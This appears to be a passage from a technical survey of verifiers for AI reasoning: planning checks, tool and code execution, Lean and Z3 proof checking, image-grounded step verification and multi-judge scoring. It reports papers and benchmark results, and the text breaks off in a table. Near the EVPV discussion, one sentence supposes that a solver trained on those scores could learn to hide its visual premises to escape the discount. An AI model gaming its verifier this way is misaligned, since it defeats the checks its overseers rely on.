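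The forward and backward agents each did well alone, and the two together did best. But using both produces twice as much text as using one, and averaging several verifications also improved the results, so some of the gain may come from the extra checking. A fairer test of combining the two directions would compare one forward and one backward check with two forward checks.

### Fixed plans and plans that a model makes

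Developers can write the checks into code instead of letting a model plan them. These checks take almost no compute to run and always work the same way, but they catch only the errors that the developers anticipated.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) uses this approach to supervise an agent that answers questions by searching a set of paragraphs. Code decides which checks run and when, starting with those that take the least compute. Seven simple rules test, for example, whether the answer is empty, whether it is an error message from a tool, and whether a "who" question got the right type of answer. If the answer passes, the full version makes an extra model call to judge whether the evidence supports it. After a fixed number of rejections, the system declines to answer and reports where it failed.

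In a pilot study with an 8-billion-parameter model, the simple rules produced 24 rejections, eight of which led to a different answer or intermediate result that then passed. The model judges made three rejections, one of which led to such a change. With the rules, the agent answered four of five questions correctly, and without them it answered none. Each question was asked twice, but the second attempts repeated the first exactly, so the full count of eight out of ten adds no evidence. The version with rules also blocked repeated actions, which alone may explain the difference, because the unsupervised agents kept calling tools until they hit a limit.

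One mistake that passed all seven rules was an ellipsis used as a placeholder for the answer. A model judge caught it, and Afoud and Wu note that a rule against it takes only three lines of code. They recommend running a model judge during development and writing rules to catch the mistakes it repeatedly finds.

Planning the agent's task, rather than its checks, made the results worse. Only 1 of 12 runs with a plan gave a right answer, compared with 12 of 15 without one. A plan divided the agent's limited number of steps among several subtasks, and a mistake in one subtask carried over to the next. In one run, the agent had to find a navigator's son but identified the wrong navigator. The result was a person's name and appeared in the search results, so it satisfied every rule.

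A fixed plan can also be a template for the model to fill in. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared templates with free plans for a judge that picks the better of two responses without using tools. The judge was right 83.9% of the time when its plan had to be a list of criteria, 84.8% when it had to be a list of questions, and 86.8% when it could plan freely. Both templates did worse than having no plan, since a version that gave its verdict without writing anything first scored 86.2%. Training the judge to prefer plans and analyses that led to right verdicts raised the score to 90.5%, but this result doesn't separate the value of the plan from that of the analysis.

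A planner's checks also depend on whether it sees the solution. Saha and colleagues' judge writes its plan before it sees the responses, so the responses can't bias the plan, but the plan also can't target a suspicious claim in them. A planner that sees only the solution can miss what the solution leaves out. If a solver answers *x*² = 4 with *x* = 2, every claim it makes may be correct, but −2 is missing. AGPV therefore also draws claims from the problem, such as "these are all the real solutions", and checks them along with the solution's claims.

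Sun and colleagues divide this work between separate model calls. One call lists the claims in an agent's record. Another lists the requirements the final result must meet. It is given the task and a description of the starting state, but not the agent's work, so the agent can't lower the standard by declaring that passing the supplied tests is enough. Models propose and run the checks, while code controls the order and computes the verdict from fixed rules.

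They tested this on 36 command-line tasks, each with five recorded runs, some successful and some not. Their system ranked a successful run first on 30 tasks. The same model did so on 24 when it only read the records and scored them with Kwok and colleagues' method. A task counted if any of the runs tied for first place had succeeded, which favours a system with only a few possible verdicts. The system could also inspect the files each run left, so the result doesn't isolate the value of planning.

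*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a looser combination. A small model groups the criteria that are likely to share evidence, and other model calls then choose their own queries.

### Does planning itself improve verdicts?

To answer this, researchers would have to compare verifiers that have the same tools and do the same amount of thinking, but differ in whether they plan. The closest evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, who removed parts of AGPV one at a time and ran each version on 170 competition problems:

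| Version of AGPV | Right answers after correction | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.1% | 154,000 |
| First plan kept for all rounds | 76.5% | 128,000 |
| No reminder to check for omissions | 72.4% | 198,000 |
| No list of key steps before checking | 71.8% | 245,000 |
| No mathematical tools | 67.1% | 55,000 |

Without the list of key steps, the system got nine fewer problems right, even though it still had its tools and used 59% more tokens. Longer thinking therefore can't explain the advantage of planning here. Updating the plan after a correction changed the score by only one problem. Tools seem to matter more than planning, although the version without tools also used about a third as many tokens.

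Each version ran only once, so chance may account for some of the nine problems. The team also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and a model that reasons at length before answering might plan its checks without a separate prompt. Finally, the team measured the accuracy of corrected answers, which depends on how well the system repairs a solution as well as on its verdicts.

Some of AGPV's checks also amount to solving the problem again. One problem is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. The solver answered 28. AGPV planned to have Python list and count every valid arrangement. This check gave the right answer, 56, so it caught the error without examining the step that caused it.

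*FactReview* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a system that checks the claims of scientific papers, partly by running their code. On 28 papers with code, the system's rate of wrongly supporting claims was 6.5%. The rate rose to 7.6% without a plan for which experiments to run, and to 8.0% when the system ran no code. Running code therefore helped little unless the system had planned which claims to test.

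Planning also uses tokens. Zou and colleagues compared AGPV with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own solution without tools. With 40,000 extra tokens per problem, Self-Refine got 59.4% of the answers right and AGPV got 54.7%. With 90,000, AGPV got 65.9% right and Self-Refine got 61.8%.

A good plan could in principle guarantee a right answer. Let *P* stand for the problem's conditions and *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ for the claims in order. If *P* and the earlier claims together imply each new claim, then *P* implies all of them. If the claims also cover everything the problem asks for, the answer is correct and complete. The guarantee holds only if the planner leaves nothing out and every check is reliable.

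Zou and colleagues' figures imply that, across four models and 680 solutions, AGPV's first check accepted about 93% of the solutions with right answers, but also about 22% of those with wrong answers.

One problem asks for every possible remainder when a formula in a positive whole number *n* is divided by 32. AGPV tried *n* from 1 to 50, added the new remainders it found to the answer, and then checked the revised answer over the same range. The answer passed with 11 remainders, although there are 16. The Python code was correct, but *n* = 51 already gives a remainder that the answer lacks.

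## What can a calculator, a program or a proof checker settle?

A shop sells a shirt for $14.40 after taking 60% off the original price, and a solver has to find the original price. The right answer is $36, because the buyer pays 40% of the original price and 0.4 × 36 = 14.40. Suppose the solver misreads "60% off" as "60% of":

1. Let *p* be the original price. Then 0.6 × *p* = 14.40.
2. Divide both sides by 0.6: *p* = 14.40 ÷ 0.6.
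3. 14.40 ÷ 0.6 = 24, so the original price was $24.

A calculator finds nothing wrong with this solution. The division is correct, and putting 24 back into the first line gives 14.40. The error lies in the equation itself, so it helps to ask three separate questions:

| Question | Answer for this solution | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the computation right? | Yes, 14.40 ÷ 0.6 is 24 | A calculator or a program |
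| Does each step follow from the earlier ones? | Yes, dividing both sides by 0.6 is valid | A proof checker, if the translation is right |
| Does the formula describe the problem? | No, the buyer pays 40% and not 60% | A reader who understands the problem |

An invalid step can also contain a correct computation. If the solver had gone from 0.6 × *p* = 14.40 to *p* = 0.6 × 14.40 = 8.64, the multiplication would be correct but the step would be invalid.

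A program can expose the wrong equation if it starts from the problem instead of the solution. Taking 60% off $24 leaves $9.60, not the sale price of $14.40. But this check works only if the verifier that writes the program interprets "60% off" correctly. If it repeats the solver's misreading, it will compute 0.6 × 24 = 14.40 and accept the answer.

### Handing arithmetic and facts to a tool

In *CRITIC* (2023), an early tool-based critic, a language model checks its own answer with tools such as a search engine and a Python interpreter, then revises the answer using the results.

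In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) tested whether tools could make very small models reliable enough to check their own solutions. They first had a model with 1 billion parameters check sums of three-digit numbers. Its accuracy fell as the sums grew from three numbers to ten, but most of this drop disappeared when the model could write and run code.

They explain the benefit with an argument about memory. Suppose a verifier must judge equations of the form *a* + *b* = *c*, where *a* and *b* range from 0 to *M* − 1 and *c* from 0 to 2*M* − 2. There are *M* × *M* × (2*M* − 1) such equations, or about two billion if *M* is 1,000. According to their theorem, a verifier without a tool can get close to the lowest possible error only by storing an amount of information about its training examples that grows with *M*³, while a verifier with a perfect addition tool needs to store none.

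This overstates how much a model must memorise to do addition, which follows a short rule. A model that had learned to add digit by digit would not need to memorise a table of sums. The argument applies better to facts such as the date of a battle, which no rule can produce. It also assumes that the verifier always sends the right numbers to the tool.

T1 uses the tool as a filter. The small model writes a tool call to check a solution, reads the result and decides whether the solution passes. A reward model built from the same small model then scores it:

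final score = *f* × *r*

Here *f* is 1 if the solution passes the tool check and 0 if it fails, and *r* is the reward model's score. A solution that fails gets 0, whatever its reward score. The table shows how many percentage points the filter added when the system chose among answers from 64 solutions per problem. The filter always used the 1-billion-parameter model, while the size of the scoring model varied.

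| Parameters in the scoring model | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 3 billion | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 4.0 |

On MATH500, the smallest of the scoring models did better with the filter than the largest did without it. The filter helped most in algebra, number theory and counting. Results got worse in geometry and on the hardest problems, where the team thinks the tool check is less effective. The filter can also reject a correct solution, and no later step in the system can restore it.

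For factual questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, the tool was a search of Wikipedia. Checking solutions against three retrieved documents raised accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1% in health, from 27.3% to 32.7% in history and from 40.0% to 44.7% in economics. The benefit depended heavily on which documents were used. With documents that GPT-4o had written for the purpose, accuracy reached 43.0% in health and 38.7% in history, but stayed the same in economics.

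### Writing and running code for each step

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to analyse each step in words, write Python code to test it, read the output and then give a verdict.

They also changed how rollouts produce labels, dividing the success rate after a step by the rate before it rather than checking only whether any rollout from the step succeeds. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that lowers the rate from 50% to 45% counts as correct (a ratio of 0.9), while one that lowers it from 50% to 30% counts as incorrect (a ratio of 0.6). A valid step in a hard problem can therefore be labeled correct even though few rollouts succeed. This change raised the ProcessBench F1 of their 7-billion-parameter verifier from 73.2 to 75.2.

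To see what the code contributed, Zhao and colleagues let the same trained verifier use only some of its abilities. These are its ProcessBench scores when it took a vote over eight checks:

| What the verifier did before its verdict | F1 |
|---|---|
| Wrote code but did not run it | 61.5 |
| Wrote code and ran it | 66.5 |
| Wrote an analysis only | 79.3 |
| Wrote an analysis and code but did not run the code | 79.9 |
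| Wrote an analysis and code and ran the code | 80.5 |

Running the code added 5.0 points when the verifier had no written analysis, but only 0.6 points when it had one. On OlympiadBench, the analysis alone scored slightly higher than the full method (78.7 against 78.4). The verifier had apparently already found, by reading, most of the errors that the code could reveal.

T1's larger gains fit this explanation, since its models were much smaller and worse at arithmetic. But the two teams measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive. In AgentV-RL, too, most of the improvement on MATH500 came without tools.

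### Correct calculations with the wrong formula

A solver can set up a science problem wrongly in many ways and still do the arithmetic correctly. Suppose a 3-kilogram cart speeds up from 2 to 6 metres per second. Its final kinetic energy, ½*mv*², is 54 joules. A solver that uses the initial speed gets 6 joules, and checking the arithmetic and units won't reveal the mistake.

*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for catching this kind of error. The solver writes each step in a fixed format that names an operation, the quantities it uses and the result with its unit. A program then runs the operation and rejects the step if the format is wrong, the result is off by more than one part in 100,000 or the units don't match. A PRM scores the remaining steps on whether they use the right formula and quantities.

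To train the PRM, the team needed wrong steps that the program would accept. They took correct steps and replaced either the formula with another from the same field or a quantity with another of the same unit, such as initial speed for final speed. A program then recalculated the result, so the arithmetic in the altered step was still correct. Training on either kind of error alone gave ProcessBench scores of about 71, and training on both gave 75.4.

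Checking with the program first also saves compute, because the PRM never has to score the steps that the program rejects. If the solver proposes *k* possible next steps and the program rejects a share ρ of them, the cost of checking them is:

cost = *k* × *C*ᵥ + (1 − ρ) × *k* × *C*ₚ

The team estimates that one check by the program takes *C*ᵥ = 0.05 billion arithmetic operations and one score from the PRM takes *C*ₚ = 14.5 billion. With four proposed steps, scoring all of them without the program takes 4 × 14.5 = 58 billion operations. In the team's test, the program removed 28% of the PRM's work, so the total with the program is 4 × 0.05 + 0.72 × 4 × 14.5, or about 42 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model needs roughly 14.5 billion operations to read a single token, so the real totals are higher, but the share saved should be similar. Measured running time fell by 22%.

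The saved compute can be used to widen the search. A search that keeps eight partial solutions at a time can keep about 11 with the same compute, since 8 × 58 ÷ 42 is about 11. The paper reports 11 in its results table but 14 in its text. With roughly equal compute, the wider search raised accuracy on MATH from 81.0% to 83.8%. When the original search kept 16 partial solutions, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.6%.

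Zi and colleagues also compared their system with a solver that wrote ordinary Python. On 100 longer MATH problems, the Python solver's code ran without an error message but implemented flawed logic in 21% of cases, compared with 5% for their system. They attribute the difference to the checks on units and structure. However, most MATH problems have no physical units, so the PRM may explain much of the difference.

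Before any of these checks, a small language model lists the quantities given in the problem. It captured all of them correctly in 95.2% of cases. In the remaining cases, the solver starts from wrong or missing information, and a program that only tests calculations cannot detect the error.

Some scientific tools are too slow to run for every check. Comparing protein sequences or processing molecules can take one to five minutes per call, according to *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper's verifier therefore reads the record of the solver's tool calls instead of running tools itself. It judges whether the solver chose a suitable tool, gave it the right arguments and used the output correctly. One error it looks for is a literature search step that pairs a real paper's title with the wrong identifier.

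The tools did run while the team collected training data. The team labeled a step incorrect if its tool call crashed, timed out after five minutes or found nothing. Other steps counted as correct only if enough rollouts from them reached the right answer, and a language model also judged how the solver had used its tools. The dataset covers 86,314 steps in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. GPT-5-Mini judged ordinary steps nearly as well as the trained verifier but did much worse on steps with tool calls.

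Sci-PRM can learn to recognize a bad tool call, but it is still a passive verifier, which means it doesn't rerun the calculation. If the record lists the right molecule and method with a plausible but false number, only rerunning the calculation would reveal the error.

### Translating a step into a theorem

A proof checker such as Lean can show that a step follows from earlier ones. But it accepts only formal statements, so a language model first has to translate the step from prose, which researchers call *autoformalisation*.

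Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, use the shirt problem as an example of a successful check. The solver's last step gives the original price as $36. GPT-4o translates it into a theorem with two premises and a goal:

- Premise: the sale price is 14.40.
- Premise: the sale price is 0.4 times the original price.
- Goal: the original price is 36.

Lean confirms the proof. However, the equation is one of the premises, so the proof doesn't show that the equation describes the problem. If the solver had written 0.6, the same kind of translation would have made 0.6 a premise, and Lean would have confirmed a proof that the price was $24.

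Safe checks a finished solution one step at a time. It allows up to three attempts at translating a step into Lean and 16 at a proof. Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, the translation failed, the prover found a proof, or the prover found none. In one set of 43,652 steps, 30,809 (about 71%) became valid Lean statements. The prover proved 81.2% of those statements, so about 57% of all steps ended with a proof.

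A Lean statement can be valid and still differ in meaning from the reasoning step. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each statement with its original step, and it rated 18.6% of the statements as poor matches. This figure is only a rough estimate because it relies on a language model's judgment.

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks steps while the solver is still working, so the solver can change course. One model translates a step into Lean. The system then translates the Lean statement back into prose, and a language model judges whether it still means the same as the original step. If it does, a prover tries to prove both the statement and its negation. Steps that pass are stored in a memory, and later translations can use them as premises. The researchers also had people examine the translations.

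The human experts found that 86% of the translations were faithful on MATH problems and 80% on the harder AIME problems. The solver called the checker about 10 times per AIME problem. If translation errors were independent, all 10 translations would be faithful in about 11% of the AIME solutions.

Translation also limited how much the prover could help. On HARDMath2, a set of difficult applied mathematics problems, Ospanov and colleagues varied the number of attempts at each stage and measured how often the solver's final answer was right:

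| Translation attempts | 1 proof attempt | 4 proof attempts | 16 proof attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 30.3% | 31.8% |
| 8 | 23.2% | 30.8% | 33.7% |

With only one translation attempt, making 16 times as many proof attempts raised accuracy by just one point. Allowing four translation attempts instead of one raised it far more.

With four attempts at each stage, HERMES raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 25.6% to 33.6% on HARDMath2 and from 50% to 70% on AIME 2025. The AIME gain is six of 30 problems. HERMES also feeds its results back to the solver, so these figures measure both how well the checker finds errors and how well the solver corrects itself.

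### Checking prose with a logic solver

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies formal checks to reasoning outside mathematics by translating each step into logic for Z3, the program that Kamoi and colleagues used to label formal steps. Suppose Charlie was born in 2005, and a solver has to decide whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One of its steps is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." Z3 can't derive this from his year of birth alone, because it has no rule relating the two. A language model therefore proposes a premise that makes the step follow: a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

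VeriCoT labels a step *contradictory* if it conflicts with what is already established, *ungrounded* if no suitable premises make it follow, and *untranslatable* if VeriCoT can't express it in its logical language. Ungrounded steps were the most common problem.

The paper's example shows how easily a formal statement can differ from its intended meaning. Feng and colleagues write that the system would find a contradiction if the step had been "at most 15". But the premise is only that Charlie is at most 18, which is compatible with an age of 15 or less. Z3 would find that the claim doesn't follow, but not that it is false. A contradiction would also require the premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

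VeriCoT passes a solution only if every step follows. The table shows how often solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, and how often their final answers were right. The last column is calculated from the team's published rates.

| Task | Solutions that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
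| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing the check is good evidence that the answer is right in logic puzzles, whose sentences are already close to formal logic. In medicine and law, most solutions fail, and those that fail have the right answer almost as often as those that pass. Some of the failed solutions may still contain bad reasoning, but many probably fail because they rely on assumptions that a human reader would accept.

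When the team showed the solver the errors and asked it to revise, the pass rate rose to 60.1% for logic puzzles, 33.4% for biomedical questions and 25.2% for tax law. The share of right answers changed by less than two points in each case. The revisions thus mainly made the reasoning easier to verify, which can help an auditor.

A model that proposes premises can propose a false one that makes faulty reasoning pass. In the shirt problem, it could support the solver's equation by proposing that "60% off" means paying 60% of the price, and every later step would then follow. VeriCoT can have a second language model judge the premises, but the decision then depends again on a model's reading. Feng and colleagues say that their system can prove only that the formal version of the reasoning follows from the premises, not that the prose or the premises are correct.

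### What does a failed proof show?

A proof attempt can fail because the step is wrong, because the translation is wrong or because the prover isn't good enough. Safe's results show that a failed proof can be weak evidence of a wrong step. Of the steps that its prover proved, 56.7% came from solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps that it failed to prove. Liu and colleagues therefore don't reject a solution over one failed proof. They trained a tiny model to turn the sequence of states into a score and combined this score with a PRM's. When choosing among five solutions by Llama 3.1 to each MATH problem, the combination was right 60.0% of the time and the PRM alone 58.1%. The combination needed four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM.

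A proof of the negation is much stronger evidence of an error than a failed proof, which may only mean that the prover is weak. If the negation is proved, the formal statement is false, so either the step or its translation is wrong. HERMES distinguishes this outcome from finding no proof in either direction, in which case it prompts the solver to proceed with care.

An invalid step need not contradict anything. Suppose a solver has established that *x*² − *x* − 6 = 0, so *x* is either 3 or −2:

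| Next claim | Does it follow? | Does it contradict what is known? |
|---|---|---|
| *x* is 3 or −2 | Yes | No |
| *x* is 3 | No | No |
| *x* is 5 | No | Yes |

The second claim is justified only if the problem adds a condition, such as *x* being positive. If the translation leaves this condition out, no prover can prove the step, even though it is correct.

Failures also cluster in certain fields. In samples of 50 steps that HERMES could neither prove nor refute, 16 of the MATH steps and 14 of the AIME steps concerned geometry. Ospanov and colleagues note that Lean's mathematical library contains over 56,000 entries on algebra but only about 5,800 on geometry. A failed proof in geometry is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a failed proof in algebra.

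### What cheaper proofs change

Provers have become far stronger since these experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The proof draws on several areas of advanced mathematics. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. A system this strong should be able to prove most steps in a school or competition problem, if the steps are true and translated correctly.

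When a stronger prover fails to prove a statement, the statement is more likely to be false. Suppose 90 of 100 translated statements are true. A prover that proves 80% of the true ones leaves 18 of them unproved, along with the 10 false ones, so only 36% of the unproved statements are false. A prover that proves 99% of the true ones leaves about one of them unproved, so roughly 92% of the unproved statements are false. Some of the false statements will still be bad translations of correct steps.

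The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took dozens of agents 11 days, so it doesn't show that every reasoning step can be proved with little compute. The theorem is also a single short statement, so mathematicians can read its formal version to confirm that it means what they intend, and Lean then checks the proof. Step checking needs a new formal statement for almost every line, and Safe produced 30,809 of them from solutions to only 500 problems. Stronger provers don't reduce the work of confirming that those statements match the original steps.

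HERMES partly addresses this problem by translating the Lean statement back into prose, which can reveal that the Lean version differs from the solver's step. But in the shirt problem, the Lean version of 0.6 × *p* = 14.40 would match the solver's equation. To find the error, the verifier has to compare the equation with the words "60% off" in the problem.

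## How does a verifier check what a step says about an image?

When a problem includes a picture, a solver can misread it and then reason correctly from the mistake. Suppose a solution starts with "the graph is a parabola" when the curve only resembles one. If every later step follows from that claim, a calculator or proof checker would find no error. The verifier has to compare the claim with the image, but Kuang and colleagues argue that a passive verifier tends to accept what the step states.

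Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026) found in *RelPRM* that VisualPRM detects wrong calculations more reliably than wrong statements about an image. For each of 100 questions from VisualProcessBench, they wrote a right and a wrong version of a calculation, and a right and a wrong version of a statement about the image. VisualPRM scored the right calculation higher in 95 of the 100 pairs, but scored the right statement higher in only 64. In a problem about a triangle, changing 20 cos 60° = 10 to 20 cos 60° = 11 lowered the step's score from 0.82 to 0.04. Wrongly calling the side next to the marked angle the "opposite" side raised the score from 0.92 to 0.96.

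The test doesn't show whether VisualPRM relies too much on the text or can't make out the image. If the text is the problem, having a model that hasn't been given the claim read the image should help. If the problem is poor vision, the verifier needs better training or a closer view of the image.

### Asking a second model an open question

Kuang and colleagues' verifier, TIM-PRM, checks each step in five parts. In their example, a heat map shows the sales of several products in several stores. The solver adds up Product 1's sales and gets 571.

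| Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Plan | The step uses values from the heat map and adds them, so both need checking |
| Tool call | Ask for the sales of Product 1 in stores A, B, C and D |
| Reply | 119, 177, 116 and 159 |
| Analysis | 119 + 177 + 116 + 159 = 571, which matches the step |
| Verdict | Correct |

The tool is a second vision model, which receives the image and the question but not the solution. If the plan lists nothing to look up, the verifier goes straight to the analysis. The verdict can be "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect".

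The wording of the question can reveal the solver's claim to the second model. If asked "Is this a parabola?", the model may agree with the claim for the same reason that the verifier would. Asking "What is the shape of the graph?" keeps the claim hidden, so the reply depends only on the image and the question.

An open question can still reveal the claim being checked. For example, "Where is the lowest point of the parabola?" assumes that the graph is a parabola. *Keep the Image in Mind* (2026), which describes a system for agents that work with images, therefore requires neutral questions that contain no expected answer. It also requires the next check to use a different region or tool, or ask for a different fact, if a reply is insufficient or contradicts an earlier one.

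Open questions don't help if the second model misreads the image. Suppose the heat map shows 177 for Store B, and each model may misread it as 117:

| Solver reads | Second model reads | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 177, total 571 | 177 | The verifier accepts a correct step |
| 117, total 511 | 177 | The verifier catches the error |
| 177, total 571 | 117 | The verifier rejects a correct step |
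| 117, total 511 | 117 | The verifier accepts a wrong step |

The last case is more likely if the solver and the second model tend to make the same mistakes, as similar models often do. The verifier's question can also be about the wrong thing. If the heat map had a fifth store that the solver overlooked, a question about stores A to D would return four accurate numbers but not reveal the error.

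### How much does TIM-PRM gain?

Kuang and colleagues trained verifiers with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, starting from Qwen3-VL, and tested them on VisualProcessBench.

| Verifier | Macro F1 on all steps | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, untrained | 51.1 | 6.0 |
| TIM-PRM-2B | 60.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.1 | 17.2 |
| TIM-PRM-8B | 61.7 | 26.4 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 55.9 | 9.9 |

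The 8B verifier scores only 0.6 points higher than its own untrained base model, though it beats much larger models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B (60.5), a result the team emphasises. On the questions from MathVision, it scores lower than the base model (58.3 against 61.7). The smaller verifier gained much more from training, probably because it had more to learn.

The 8B verifier improved more at finding the first error, although its score of 26.4 is still low. On questions from MMMU, a test covering many academic subjects, VisualPRM scored slightly higher than TIM-PRM-8B at finding the first error (16.4 against 13.4).

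VisualPRM's overall score is also uncertain. Gui and colleagues list it at 62.0 instead of 55.9, which would put it level with TIM-PRM-8B. They count a step as correct if its score is above 0.8, and a different cutoff could explain the gap. They also leave neutral steps out of the score, while Kuang and colleagues count them as correct.

Kuang and colleagues' main results include no run of the trained verifier without its tool, so the tool's share of the gain is unknown. They did vary the size of the second model while keeping the 2B verifier:

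| Second model | Macro F1 of the 2B verifier |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 60.3 |

The paper describes this as a consistent improvement with size, but the 30B model did no better than the 8B one. Even with a second model no larger than itself, the verifier scored 7.5 points above its untrained base, so better image perception in the second model can't explain most of the 9.2-point gain. The extra weight on flawed solutions in training explains part of the gain, and the written analysis and the independent question may explain more.

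The 8B verifier called the tool on 21.6% of correct steps and 20.4% of incorrect ones, so it judged about four out of five incorrect steps without asking anything about the image. Many of those steps may contain no visual claim, but the figures give no evidence that the verifier checks incorrect steps more closely. The verifier prompt in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) instead requires one visual check in almost every case.

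*MM-VeriAgent* (2026) does report results with tools removed, but for a different task, detecting misleading combinations of text and images. With all tools, it identified the type of misinformation with 70.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 58.3% without the tools that compare the text with the image and to 67.2% without those that check the image for signs of manipulation, so the comparison tools contributed more.

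### Extracting the facts once

TIM-PRM asks new questions for every step of every solution. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, read the image only once per problem. Their method, Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), works as follows:

1. The solver writes its solution and states which visual fact each step relies on, if any.
2. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, the *extractor*, lists facts from the image without seeing the solution. They include numbers, relations such as "parallel", and the way the parts of a figure fit together. Each fact has a confidence between 0 and 1.
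3. A program compares the solver's stated facts with the list and gives each one a support score *p*.
4. The program combines the support scores into one reliability score for the solution.
5. If reliability is low, the program discounts the verifier's scores for all steps that rely on the image.

For *m* stated facts, reliability is approximately the geometric mean of their support scores:

reliability = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

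discount factor = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (reliability − 0.5)))

Step scores run from −1 (wrong) to 1 (correct), and the program multiplies the score of each visual step by the discount factor.

In the paper's example, an extractor lists measurements for a cone on top of a cylinder. The list gives the cylinder's radius as 3 cm (confidence 0.95), its height as 8 cm (0.92) and the cone's height as 4 cm (0.88). If a solver gives the same three values, the reliability is 0.92 and the discount factor is 0.98, so a step score of 0.8 barely changes. If it instead gives the cone's height as 6 cm, the list does not support that value. A tiny constant keeps the reliability above zero, but it is only about 0.01, and the step score drops from 0.8 to less than 0.01.

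The discount moves scores towards 0, which means "unsure", so it also weakens correct rejections. If the verifier had rightly given a visual step −0.8, that score would rise to almost 0, and the flawed solution could move up in a ranking. One unsupported fact also discounts every visual step, including those that don't depend on it. A number that the extractor left out counts as unsupported, just like one that contradicts the list. The program also accepts numbers that differ by less than 15%, so it would miss a solver's misreading of 177 as 197.

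The team's own verifier, EVPV-PRM, scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench. They also tested it with different evidence:

| Evidence available | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.5 |
| Image and a description in prose | 63.4 |
| Image and an empty list of facts | 62.1 |
| Image and facts in scrambled form | 59.8 |
| Extracted facts without the image | 54.9 |
| Neither image nor facts | 48.2 |

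Adding the extracted facts to the image raises the verifier's score by 5.4 points. TIM-PRM doesn't report this kind of comparison. Scrambled facts were worse than no facts. The list can't replace the image, since removing the image lowered the score by 12.5 points.

The gain probably comes from showing the verifier the facts rather than from the discount. According to the paper, a step counts as correct on this benchmark if its score is above 0. The discount multiplies the score by a positive number, so it can't change which steps count as correct. Yet the paper also reports that changing the discount's threshold moved the F1 score by up to 0.7 points, so its description of the scoring seems incomplete.

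Wang and colleagues also added EVPV to general models that served as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was well ahead of TIM-PRM even without EVPV, improved from 67.1 to 68.6. Qwen3-VL-235B improved most, from 58.5 to 65.5. This is surprising because the much smaller extractor had learned to list facts from examples that Qwen3-VL-235B itself prepared with access to correct solutions. The large model could evidently describe images well but used this ability poorly when judging steps, and listing the facts separately seems to have helped.

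The method depends on the accuracy of both lists. Human annotators checked the extracted facts for 534 problems and found that the image supported 82% of the facts. It supported only 74% of the extracted relations, so the extractor is weakest on the kind of claim that VisualPRM also judged badly. Solvers usually declared when a step needed the image, but an 8-billion-parameter solver failed to do so for 10.6% of these steps, and a 38-billion-parameter solver for 1.2%. The discount doesn't apply to undeclared steps, so a solver trained on these scores might learn to leave its visual premises unstated.

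EVPV saves fewer model calls than its design suggests. For eight solutions of ten steps each, it needs one call to the extractor and 80 to the verifier. TIM-PRM would need about 97 calls, based on Wang and colleagues' estimate of how often it uses its tool. The saving in computation may be larger, because TIM-PRM writes out a plan and an analysis, while EVPV-PRM returns only a score.

### Combining three judges

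In *A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification*, Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) use disagreement between judges as a warning sign. The solver proposes three versions of each next step. Three judges then score each version from 0 to 1 without seeing one another's scores. One judges whether the image supports the step, one whether it follows logically, and one whether it stays on the question. The method needs no training because all three judges are the same general model with different prompts.

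The method then adjusts the scores as if the judges were playing a game. Each judge *i* wants its final score *s*ᵢ to be close to the average of the other two, but also to its own original score *x*ᵢ:

payoff = −(*s*ᵢ − average of the other two)² − λᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²

A larger λ keeps a judge's final score closer to its original score. λ is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge. The final scores are the game's *Nash equilibrium*, at which no judge can improve its payoff by changing only its own score. The system accepts a step if the mean of the final scores is above 0.6 and their average distance from that mean is below 0.1.

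The table applies these rules to three sets of scores that Sinha and colleagues discuss:

| Original scores (visual, logical, contextual) | Final scores | Average | Disagreement | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Yes |
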